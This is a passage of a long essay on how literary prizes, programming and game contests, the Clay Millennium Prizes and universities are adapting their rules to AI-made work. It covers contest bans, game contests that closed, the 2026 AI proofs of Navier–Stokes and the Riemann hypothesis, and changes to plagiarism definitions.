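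Organisers could limit the share of AI text, but Kudan's 5% shows how little a share reveals. A writer could also reword every sentence of a generated draft and truthfully report that none of the AI's sentences remained, though this would not change who invented the story. The Caine policy on edited text addresses this case.

A rule can also depend on the type of software used, as SFWA's partly does in accepting "rules-based" tools. But few writers know what runs inside their word processor, and its maker can replace an old grammar checker with an LLM in a routine update. Apparently for this reason, an SFWA committee is compiling a library of common writing tools with advice on switching off their AI features.

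SFWA and the Caine Prize both rely mostly on what the software did, accepting correction but not composition. The distinction is clear in extreme cases, but a grammar tool that recasts a whole sentence is both correcting and composing. SFWA's guidance disqualifies a writer who asks an LLM to rewrite a passage for consistency, while a writer who got much the same help from a grammar tool might remain eligible for the Caine. The Bath Novel Awards' *Prize terms and submissions information* goes further, excluding anything "originated, written or edited by artificial intelligence". Read literally, that covers an AI's correction to a comma. The rule would probably also exclude Kudan's novel, even if she had composed every line, because of what she said about its origins.

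The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, takes a looser approach. SFWA reports that the guild used the legal term *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter, to define which books it can still certify as human-authored. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as too small to matter.

Because no natural threshold separates checking from drafting, there is a good argument for banning AI altogether, a rule that everybody can remember. One pasted paragraph is enough to break a ban, whereas a writer accused of exceeding an allowance for "assistance" can always claim to have stayed within it. A ban also keeps its meaning as models improve, while a rule that lets writers delegate everything except the final wording will leave them less and less to do. Some writers object to the tools themselves. SFWA's survey, which had drawn 1,930 responses by February 9, included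 the position that writers have no ethical use for a technology developed through piracy. An association of authors can reasonably refuse to honour work made with it. Even so, SFWA needed a list of exceptions within two months, and the ban still depends on writers admitting what they did.

The case for judging the text alone starts from the reader, who gets nothing but the words. A judge who thought Kudan's novel almost flawless had no reason to think less of it after her speech. Prizes don't usually ask how much an editor or a spouse rewrote. Judges who look only at the text need no declarations, detectors or forensic investigators, and Kundizeza would have been spared a month under suspicion. The Nebula rules even describe the awards' purpose as "to honor works in each category", which makes the writer's method seem irrelevant. (That sentence introduces a ban on vote-trading, so it probably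 shouldn't carry much weight, and Ristau's first announcement said that the awards "honor writers and the work they create".)

The Akutagawa and Caine prizes could not consistently judge the text alone, because one is for rising authors and the other for African ones, and a judge cannot tell from a story whether its author qualifies. The Nebulas have no such condition, so they could most easily judge the text alone, yet they have the strictest ban of the three. A text-only prize would also have to cope with its entries. More than 7,800 writers entered the 2026 Commonwealth prize, according to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026). If the prize allowed any method, each of them could generate a hundred stories and submit the best, much as Jason Allen chose from his 900 renderings. The judges would then be rewarding good taste in stories rather than the ability to write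 them.

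## Programming and game-making competitions

Online programming contests have always judged more or less only the submitted work, which most literary prizes are reluctant to do. Contestants write programs to solve a set of problems and submit them to a website, which runs each program on hidden test data and passes or fails it. Broadly, whoever solves the most problems ranks highest, and speed breaks ties. Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, uses the results to update a rating that each contestant keeps from round to round.

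The organisers receive only the code and the time it arrived, but they can still catch contestants who copy from each other, because copied programs look alike. Codeforces counts it as evidence of cheating when two contestants submit matching code that nobody had published online before the round. This test assumed that contestants who got help would get it from another person, whose code would also turn up elsewhere. A language model can write a fresh program for everybody who asks, so two contestants can have all their work done for them without their programs matching.

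### Advent of Code drops its leaderboard

Eric Wastl has published Advent of Code, a series of small programming puzzles, every December since 2015. For ten years, a global leaderboard ranked each day's fastest solvers. The Wikipedia article *Advent of Code* reports that some participants used generative AI. In 2023 Wastl asked only that they wait until the day's leaderboard had filled before letting AI work unattended, because "the leaderboards are for human competitors".

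Eric Wastl removed Advent of Code's global leaderboard in 2025. AI may well have contributed, but his explanation doesn't mention it. He writes that the leaderboard was one of the largest sources of stress for him, for the infrastructure and for many users. People went "way outside the spirit of the contest", and some even tried to knock the site offline by flooding it with traffic. Many others wrongly decided that they were bad programmers because their times were slower.

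Smaller private leaderboards remain, and whoever runs one sets its rules, including whether members may use AI. Wastl himself says people should not use AI on the puzzles at all, and he compares it to sending a friend to the gym and expecting to get stronger yourself.

The event evidently survived the removal of its global leaderboard. Completion figures from Advent of Code (2025) show that 169,089 people finished both halves of the first puzzle and 21,011 finished both halves of the twelfth and last. Some of them presumably used AI, but they no longer pushed anyone else down a global ranking. Advent of Code (2026) has no global leaderboard either.

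### Codeforces restricts the tool

Codeforces restricted AI use because it needs its ranking. The Decoder links the decision to OpenAI's o1, then newly released, which reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests and outperformed 93% of competitors. On September 14, the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (2024), wrote in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* that models which had recently struggled with the simplest tasks were reaching "new heights that cannot be overlooked".

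The rule applies during contests, and people may still practise with AI. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem but not to summarise or interpret it. They may also use code completion, which proposes the next few words or lines as a programmer types, for syntax and minor suggestions. They may not give an AI any part of a problem to get code or a description of the solution, or ask it to fix a program that the site has rejected. Within five days, Mirzayanov had extended the rule to unrated rounds whose announcements say it applies. The permissions and bans were still in place in April 2026.

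Contestants quickly raised difficult cases. One asked how getting an AI to write Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, differed from pasting it from a file prepared beforehand, as many regulars do. The code could be identical. Another pointed out that an AI could write a different program for each person, which would be almost impossible to detect. Mirzayanov replied that Codeforces also couldn't tell whether a contestant was working alone or "generating all the ideas with a large team". He thought online contests had never been able to enforce every rule strictly and depended on most people following the rules anyway.

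Evidence of the effect is thin. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reported moving up from 3,141st place to 3,017th after Codeforces removed cheaters from a round at the end of 2025. The 124 people removed were just under 4% of the 3,140 who had ranked higher, although the contestant concluded that over 4% of the top 3,000 had cheated with AI. The ranking doesn't show how they cheated, and the figure excludes anyone Codeforces failed to catch.

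Um_nik, a leading competitor who also coordinates rounds, accepts that nobody can completely prevent AI cheating online. He concedes that someone correctly predicted AI would solve problems at his level within a year. He says Codeforces' instructions for problem writers don't include making problems hard for AI, and he doubts they ever will.

### How AtCoder's ban spread

The Japanese site AtCoder tried to set problems that AI couldn't solve. It runs contests at several levels and extended its restrictions on AI as the technology improved, so its announcements are a rough record of what AI could do. The earliest restrictions, in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI*, applied only to the Beginner Contests. AtCoder exempted the harder Regular and Grand Contests because it had designed them to require more flexible thinking.

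AtCoder later imposed a stricter ban on AI in its Beginner and Regular Contests. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC*, it said that AI's overall effect on ratings was "not significant at present", but that it was acting because users were dissatisfied and the contests had become much less enjoyable. It exempted the Grand Contests, where it planned to include only problems that AI could not solve correctly. For a while it also exempted the upper division of the Regular Contests, but it ended this exemption when AI became able to solve a significant portion of the easier problems there, according to *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*.

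In October 2025, AtCoder extended the ban to the Grand Contests, ending the exemption for problems beyond AI's reach. Under the rules summarised in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, contestants may use generative AI only to translate problems, with a prompt that AtCoder supplies. They may not use the code completion that Codeforces permits.

AtCoder's heuristic contests (AHCs), in which programs compete for the best score on a problem too hard to solve perfectly, resisted AI longest. Contestants could use AI for ideas and code, but could not have it repeatedly improve a program by checking the score. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* explains that AtCoder decided in 2026 to change this rule for the short contests too, because AI could now do a wide range of the tasks at a high level. For the long contests, *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (July 2026)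 considers one division for humans only and another for people using AI. AtCoder first proposed allowing ordinary chatbots even if they ran their own tests, since users can't easily tell what happens inside them. It later crossed out that proposal and promised an explicit rule.

### Contests in a supervised room

The best-known in-person contest is the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for teams of university students. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems from that year's World Finals in Baku, one more than the best student team. Google DeepMind's Gemini solved 10. The companies ran their systems separately from the students, so neither result affected the teams' medals.

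The students could not have asked those models for help. The ICPC (2024) rules for one of its on-site contests require contestants to give their phones to their coaches and enter the room empty-handed. They may not use the internet or talk to anyone except teammates and designated staff, and a supervisor goes with them to the toilet. The list of forbidden objects includes MP3 players and iPods, so it probably dates from long before chatbots existed. The rules still keep chatbots out because they cut contestants off from outside helpers of any kind.

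In *supervised assessment*, people take a test under observation so that the organisers know which tools they used. It doesn't depend on how good AI is or how its code looks. A contestant could still smuggle in a phone, but that is an old problem, and supervisors can check for it. The drawback is the expense of rooms, computers, staff and travel. That expense grows with the number of contestants, and the Codeforces user who complained about cheats had more than 3,000 people ahead of them in a single online round.

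### Two contests that closed

A supervised room suits problems that take a few hours, but making a game can take months. In November 2026, two game contest organisers gave up, one permanently and the other for at least the year.

The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) started the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge in 2014 to interest schoolchildren in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Children worked alone or in teams of up to four, and submitted a game, a recording of it and a document describing how they had designed it. The official rules required a game to be "solely the Registrant's original work", without help from any outside "individual or entity". The organisers plainly didn't read "entity" to include a chatbot, though the word could be stretched that far. The contest's page *The challenge* said teams could use AI if they personalised what it produced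 and explained their use in the design document. It gave the example of small chunks of AI code within large sections of a team's own.

A game made entirely by AI therefore broke the contest's published guidance, so submitting one did not comply with even the letter of that guidance. It isn't clear how many children did so. Ernicke notes in *Zu viel KI* that the claim comes from a Reddit user who said they were a judge, that nobody has independently confirmed it, and that ACER released no figures. The user also guessed that government funding had played a part. ACER's explanation was more general. Parrish (2026) reports in *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop* that Cathy Zemaitis, ACER's head of student learning, blamed the rise of generative AI for "making it harder to judge what students made themselves" and for moving the programme away from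 its original purpose.

The judges had few ways to identify AI-made games. *AI AND TUTORIAL USE* told them to assume good faith and score games on evidence of learning. If they were suspicious, they could check whether the design document contained personal reflections and had a consistent voice. That might have exposed a careless child in 2023, but a chatbot can now write the reflections too. The self-described judge complained that it was very hard to tell which games were AI-made, and that judges could hardly give them zero when the games industry was adopting the same tools. Inagawa (2026), who relays the complaint for the Japanese site Game Spark, adds that ACER had no plans to adapt the rules to AI-assisted development or to hold a replacement event.

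ACER may have had an alternative to closing the contest. Its rules limited the finals to 30 entries, and judges could have asked those teams to explain their code on a video call. This would have protected the prizes but done less for the contest's purpose. ACER wanted every child who entered to learn something by making a game, and a child who has AI make it learns much less, whether or not a judge finds out. But children who now have no contest to enter also learn much less. A parent wrote on Reddit that their teenage son and his friends had entered for several years and met regularly to work on their games, and that the boy was "visibly gutted" by the news.

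The Atari Homebrew Awards honour new amateur games for old Atari machines. Their organiser, James, who goes by ZeroPage Homebrew, called off the ninth edition on November 23. He wrote that some developers were releasing several games a week with AI's help (Gach (2026), in *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games*, quotes the announcement at length). Models could now produce a full game without the developer "writing a single line of code", according to the passage in McFerran (2026), *'I Saw No Path Forward'*. ACER accepted one entry a year from each child or team, so it already had, in effect, a *volume cap*, a limit on how many submissions one person may make in a given period. The Atari awards had no submissions to cap, because James considered every game released during the year.

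James, unlike ACER, went through the possible rules in public. He wanted to reward only games that people had coded, and had no interest, as Chalk (2026), in *AI kills another coding competition*, quotes him, in honouring "the output of large language models". Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* sets out the three rules he rejected:

- Excluding every game with any trace of AI would have shut out talented programmers who had perhaps used it only for a repetitive chore such as entering data.
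- Admitting everything would have put games that AI made in days beside games that people had coded by hand for months, and the second group could fairly have complained.
- Setting a maximum share of AI work would have required measuring it. No standard exists for doing so, many developers keep quiet about their use, and some refused to answer even when James asked them several times.

He hopes to bring the awards back once things settle down.

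### Choosing a response

Removing the ranking takes the least effort of these responses and needs no enforcement, but it only works for contests that don't need one. Wastl wants people to enjoy the puzzles and improve, so people who hand them to an AI mostly harm themselves. Codeforces can't remove its ratings, because many people come for them. Employers also need a ranking when they use timed coding tests to choose between applicants, as Anthropic did with a take-home test for engineers.

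Restricting AI tools keeps a contest open to thousands of people at home, but it puts honest contestants at a disadvantage against those who ignore the restriction. Codeforces already had experience with this problem. AtCoder's stricter ban is easier to understand than a rule separating minor suggestions from core logic, but it is no easier to enforce against someone competing alone at home. AtCoder's remark about ratings also suggests that a contest can suffer before AI has much effect on the results, because contestants stop trusting those ranked above them.

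Only a supervised room gives organisers good evidence of who did the work. For contests that can't use one, a separate ranking may be a better last resort than closing. Organisers of capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software, have tried both separate rankings and bans. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids even autocomplete, arguing that the best strategy had become tuning AI agents instead of learning. sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026*, by an organiser who also chose a strict ban, describes how the Kalmar contest let teams that declared little use of AI appear on a "humans only" scoreboard. That scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. The Atari awards could try something similar by considering only games whose developers submit them as hand-coded. Some developers might still lie, but James would no longer have to chase those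 who won't answer.

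## The Millennium Prize and the AI proofs of 2026

Most of the contests described so far test who can do something well, but the Millennium Prizes are closer to payment for a result. On May 24, 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, founded by the American businessman Landon T. Clay, offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. It set no time limit, according to its book *Millennium Prize Problems*. By the start of 2026 it had awarded only one prize, for Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman put the proof online in 2002 and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, but he turned the money down, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

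In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians released computer-checked AI proofs for two more Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, within eleven weeks of each other. The institute has to decide whether its 2018 rules allow it to pay the prizes, and to whom. It does not need detectors or raw files to establish AI use, because the mathematicians said that AI had done much of the work.

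### The rules of 2018

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, dated September 26, 2018, sets four conditions for a prize:

- A "Qualifying Outlet" has published the solution. Normally this means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and a published process for getting experts to verify papers.
- At least two years have passed since then.
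- The solution has achieved "general acceptance in the global mathematics community".
- It satisfactorily answers the questions in the problem's official description.

The institute judges the last two conditions at its sole discretion. As evidence of acceptance, it may consider how many articles, books and conferences discuss the solution, how good they are, and whether the solution has won other awards. Once it is satisfied and the two years are up, it may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and decide after the committee reports. Its deliberations stay confidential for 50 years unless it agrees to release them, and it does not have to explain its decision to anyone.

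The institute does not accept direct submissions for the Millennium Prizes. It relies on hearing about any plausible solution, which the rules call "effectively unmissable". This protects it from the kind of flood of submissions that overwhelmed *Clarkesworld*, because anyone who produces a proof with a chatbot must first persuade a journal to publish it. Journals presumably receive those submissions instead.

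Rule 8 covers who gets the money. "Any person" except the institute's insiders may be eligible, and several solvers or their heirs may share a prize. The institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier by other people, and it may include them in the award. If it can't settle who deserves the credit, it may give no prize. The rules don't mention AI or restrict how a solver finds a proof.

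### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. In compact notation, for a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, and *p* is its pressure. The first equation is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, applied to a small piece of fluid. The left side is the acceleration. Its first term is how fast the velocity changes at a fixed point, and its second is the change that comes from the fluid moving to where the flow is faster or slower. The right side adds up the forces. Friction within the fluid is νΔ*u*, where the positive number ν is the viscosity (high for honey, low for water) and Δ, the Laplacian, measures how the velocity at a point differs from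 the velocity around it. The push from high pressure towards low is −∇*p*, and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time (a singularity, or blow-up). A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations fail as a model of fluids.

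Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official description for the prize. A solver has to prove one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in every direction | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
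| C | Infinite in every direction | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts for all time |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force | The same as C |

A "smooth" function can be differentiated any number of times, so it has no jumps, corners or infinite values. A and C also require the solution's total energy to stay bounded, and the force in C must fade quickly at great distances and late times.

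The two positive statements thus set the outside force to zero, while the two negative ones let the solver choose a force. The opposite of A is that some smooth flow breaks down with no outside force, which is a stronger claim than C. Proving it would also prove C, because zero is a smooth force. But a proof of C that needs a nonzero force leaves A open, since it's possible that smooth flows break down only when a force acts on them.

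Fefferman did this on purpose. He offers the four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

### How the proof uses a force

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving, and it forms a vortex that spirals inward while stretching "like spaghetti". The centre of the vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit, yet the total energy stays finite.

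Rearranging the equation shows why a force helps:

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\,\Delta u + \nabla p.$$

A mathematician can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, put it into the right side of the equation and read off the force that would produce it. Usually this achieves nothing, because the force becomes infinite along with the flow and so isn't smooth. The hard part is finding a flow for which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth, and OpenAI's agents found one.

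The strategy came from two Spanish researchers working without AI, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, and combine them into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had used this to find singularities in a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. But adding infinitely many smooth forces can produce a force that isn't smooth, so their results did not meet the prize's conditions.

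OpenAI ran an unreleased model as many separate agents that could message each other. It gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. After roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to build on. A group of about 10,000 reached the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to turn the proof into Lean code and check it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine, which is more than the prize is worth. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

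### Whether the force is a loophole

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* says that most experts omit the force when they state the problem, because they assumed a blow-up would be the same with or without it. The magazine considers the problem solved as written, but not necessarily the version many experts have in mind. Some of them may feel that OpenAI won through a loophole. The method depends so heavily on the force that it isn't clear whether anyone can extend the proof to work without it.

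OpenAI's example needs a force because the fluid starts at rest and would stay there if nothing pushed it. The company's Euler result needed no force, which may encourage people who expect the same of Navier–Stokes. But the Euler equations have no friction to smooth out the motion, and even a tiny amount of friction changes how a fluid behaves.

Fefferman doesn't seem to feel cheated. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved", he told Quanta Magazine, and he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI defends the result by arguing that the breakdown develops through the motion of the fluid itself, since nobody put in an infinite force by hand.

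Fefferman and OpenAI have the better case. The official description plainly allows a force, so this is not a disputed reading like the one over the Maryland ram. Using one would be letter compliance only if it defeated the problem's purpose, and the best evidence of that purpose is Fefferman's own judgment, written long before the dispute, that the leeway kept the heart of the problem. He may have been wrong. If A turns out to be true, mathematicians will probably say that the heart of the problem was always the unforced case. But the institute published four acceptable answers, and it can hardly reject the third because it was easier than expected.

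AI also had little to do with this gap. The hidden assumption was that a force makes no real difference, and two people had been exploiting it with pen and paper for years. They might well have closed the gap themselves. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves", Martínez-Zoroa said.

Rule 5(c) lets the institute pay a small award from its other funds, and keep the $1 million for a real solution, if somebody finds a counterexample but the original problem "survives after reformulation or elimination of some special case". The rule fits the present situation well, because mathematicians could reformulate the problem without the force and it would survive.

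However, rule 5(c) applies only to "the other Problems". Under rule 5(b), a resolution of Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation, goes through the standard evaluation for the full prize "in either direction". This was reasonable, since a breakdown is a complete answer under the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem. The institute would therefore have to amend or stretch its own rules to give OpenAI's result the small award. The rules allocate only $1 million to each problem, so if the institute pays for C, whoever later settles A will apparently get nothing.

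Rule 5(d) also excludes any paper that doesn't address the specific questions in the official description, even if it answers "closely related scientific questions". Those questions don't cover the Euler equations, so the proofs that they blow up don't qualify for the prize, although Scientific American considered such a result worthy of any award in mathematics.

### Credit for Navier–Stokes

Two other mathematicians were close behind OpenAI, or possibly ahead of it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, had worked for about a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. In August they proved that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force, and checked the proof in Lean. Buckmaster posted their results just before midnight on September 7, about twelve hours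 before OpenAI's announcement, with a statement alleging that OpenAI had turned to forcing after hearing about their work. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI had trained its model on data that included the pair's private prompts.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It also points out that the proofs differ considerably, and recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler result. The two sides describe their conversations that weekend quite differently. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), sees the larger issue as whether researchers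 can safely use the big AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

Rule 8 doesn't help much with that issue, because it protects only published insights. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers qualify easily. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's solution closely follows a strategy suggested by those two and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. But even if Buckmaster's suspicion proved correct, the clause on earlier work wouldn't cover a private prompt, which isn't a publication. The institute could still consider the matter when settling attribution, and could refuse a prize if attribution remained unsettled.

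A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted the clause on earlier work and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute can't give it to an AI. The idea is attractive, though the clause provides for "inclusion" in an award, which implies that somebody else is the main winner. The institute interprets its own rules and could probably stretch the word. A more practical obstacle is that a qualifying outlet must first publish the proof, and OpenAI may have little reason to seek publication because it doesn't need the money.

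### The Riemann hypothesis and human understanding

The Riemann hypothesis has no loophole of this kind. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers *s* is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, which is why so much of number theory depends on the answer.

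Alpöge's proof with Claude was checked by computer, which settles the question of correctness with more assurance than any committee of referees could offer. Checking a major proof usually takes months, as the mathematician Kit Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean community needed only a day, because people just had to confirm that the statement the computer had checked was the Riemann hypothesis.

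In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of December 4, 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and predicted an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when computers and formal verification were far less developed, but maintained that the principles behind the rules remain valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

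The rules require general acceptance of a proof and don't mention understanding. Until recently the two usually went together, because mathematicians accepted a long proof when enough specialists had worked through it and could explain why it was true. With a proof in Lean, everybody can accept that a theorem is true because the computer has checked it, even if nobody can explain why. The rules therefore rested on an unstated assumption that acceptance comes from understanding, which the institute has now stated.

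Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by August 22, but Buckmaster called the first version the model had written "the most horrendous I have ever read". The pair then began working through it step by step to make it readable. When they had to publish early, Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said could only be described as "AI slop".

The Clay Mathematics Institute can also show that it cared about understanding before the AI proofs arrived. Its page *Navier-Stokes Equation*, last changed in 2023, explains that the institute wants a proof because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Fefferman's description of the problem ends by calling our understanding of these equations very primitive and suggesting that a solution will probably need deep new ideas. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes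 Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the mathematician Terence Tao compares such problems to lighthouses that draw scientists' efforts, and worries that AI systems which solve them with little human input could weaken people's understanding of the field.

There is a case against making understanding a condition. One of the institute's three stated purposes for the prizes is to recognise "achievements in mathematics of historic magnitude", and a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is such an achievement whether or not anybody can follow it. Understanding is also hard to measure, and the institute hasn't said how many people must understand a proof, or how well. An author who has met every published condition could fairly object to a further one that nobody can define. That objection is weaker because the rules don't fix the meaning of "general acceptance". They leave it to the institute,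 which may consider any factor that indicates a consensus, so it can take understanding into account without changing the rules.

The evidence it lists may need more careful reading than before. Articles and conferences about a proof used to be decent evidence that people had absorbed it, but many will now be about what AI means for mathematics. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Thorne's talk on the proof packed the lecture theatre at Cambridge. That turnout shows how much mathematicians want to understand the proof, but doesn't show how many of them do.

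The rules also contain no clause for people who explain a proof after it is found. Suppose a number theorist spends two years turning the code into an argument that other specialists can follow. By the institute's account, that person will have supplied what was missing. Yet the clause on credit covers only insights that came before the solution, and someone who explained a finished proof would probably not count as a "solver".

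### The earliest possible award

The two-year waiting period starts with publication in a qualifying outlet, so Lean's certificate didn't start it. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof on January 15, 2027, the institute can't begin its formal evaluation until January 15, 2029. It then has to decide that the proof deserves detailed consideration, appoint a committee and wait for a report, which the committee must deliver "within a reasonable time". Six months for this would be quick, so an award before the second half of 2029 seems unlikely. The institute must pay within 90 days of telling the winner.

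The Clay Mathematics Institute could save a little time by relaxing its conditions for publication outlets, which the rules allow when experts advise that a published solution is "likely to be correct". A Lean-certified proof easily passes that test. If the institute counted Alpöge's own release on November 20, 2026 as publication, the wait would end on November 20, 2028, eight weeks sooner. But the institute shows no sign of wanting to hurry. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the process as "deliberately unhurried", and the December statement calls that pace valuable.

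The delay has survived the arrival of AI better than one might expect, considering that its original purpose has mostly gone. The rules require a solution to survive two years of "rigorous examination", which gave mathematicians time to find mistakes. Lean now does that almost at once. But people still need the two years to understand the proofs and argue about who deserves credit, and these take as long as they ever did. (AI may speed up the first. Nothing in the rules prevents a model from writing the explanation, provided that people can follow it.)

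### Persons and referees

Other clauses are harder to apply to AI. The sentence that makes "any person" eligible is mainly meant to exclude the institute's own people. It rules out anyone who is a "disqualified person" under the American tax code. That category includes certain companies as well as individuals, so a company could perhaps argue that it is a person too. The reference to solvers' heirs suggests that the drafters were thinking of humans. They probably never considered whether "person" excluded machines, just as Hart's rule-maker hadn't considered toy cars.

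The wording does not exclude Alpöge, since he is a person, he announced the proof, and no rule limits the tools he could use. It is less clear whether he "solved" the problem in the sense that the institute wants to honour. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes Martin Bridson, the institute's president, as saying that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that "We haven't decided". With Navier–Stokes, even finding a candidate is difficult. The European Mathematical Society notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author, while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. If the institute wanted to honour a person, it would have to choose between the staff who wrote the prompts and the researchers whose strategy the agents followed, or perhaps decide that nobody qualifies.

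The requirement for a refereed journal is harder to apply. A qualifying journal must have a process to ensure that suitable experts review and verify each paper. Forshaw puts the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at about 250,000 pages. A referee who read one line a second for eight hours a day, without a day off, would finish in about 590 days and would still know less about whether the proof is correct than someone who had run it through Lean.

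Referees could more usefully check that the formal statement matches the official problem, run the code themselves, and judge whether the accompanying article explains the main ideas. Quanta Magazine calls the first check the crucial part of verification that people still have to do. It would take more care for Navier–Stokes than for the Riemann hypothesis, because statement C includes conditions on smoothness, energy and the force, and an error in formalizing any of them could mean that Lean had checked a different theorem. An editor could reasonably describe these checks as verification by experts, though the people who wrote the rule surely imagined somebody reading the proof.

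No journal will print a 250,000-page proof, so unless somebody shortens it a great deal, the published article will have to summarise the argument and refer readers to the code. But the institute "will not consider supplementary material submitted by the author". Although the drafters presumably wanted to discourage authors from sending in extra explanations, the clause, read literally, might also exclude the code. An article without the code may not be the "complete mathematical solution" that rule 5 requires.

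## University coursework and examinations

A university sets a first-year essay on the causes of the First World War to find out what the student knows and can do, and an essay written by a chatbot shows neither. The Clay Mathematics Institute, by contrast, wants the proofs it pays for, whoever or whatever finds them. When chatbots arrived, many university misconduct codes did not clearly cover chatbot-written essays, because the codes defined plagiarism as taking something from another person.

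### Plagiarism from nobody

For years the University of Oxford defined plagiarism as presenting "someone else's work or ideas" as one's own. The 2023–24 handbook of Hingham High School in Massachusetts similarly defined it as the "unauthorized use or close imitation of the language and thoughts of another ..." (quoted in Levenson, 2024, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

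Plagiarism rules that refer to "someone" else's work or to an "author" don't clearly cover a chatbot's essay. Those words normally refer to people, and a chatbot composes its answer when the student asks for it, so nobody wrote the sentences first. Examiners also have no original to compare the essay with. According to the Munich administrative court's ruling, *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (VG München, 2023), the Technical University of Munich excluded an applicant over an AI-written essay but said the case wasn't about plagiarism, because ChatGPT writes new texts and it was impossible to produce an original.

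Lawyers can apply a plagiarism rule to AI-generated text by asking what the rule is for. The DFN legal presentation *Täuschung durch KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024) says the purpose is to show where ideas come from. On that reading, it doesn't matter whether a human wrote the text a student copied.

Oxford replaced "someone else's" work with work "from another source" in its definition of plagiarism, and added that the definition covers AI-generated material unless the university has authorised its use, for instance to help a student with a disability. Hingham's 2024–25 handbook lists unauthorised use of AI as an example of cheating. Law360's *New AI Policy At Columbia Law Permits Use Within Guardrails* reports that Columbia Law School students may use AI to "support learning", but that the school restricts its use for written work and original arguments.

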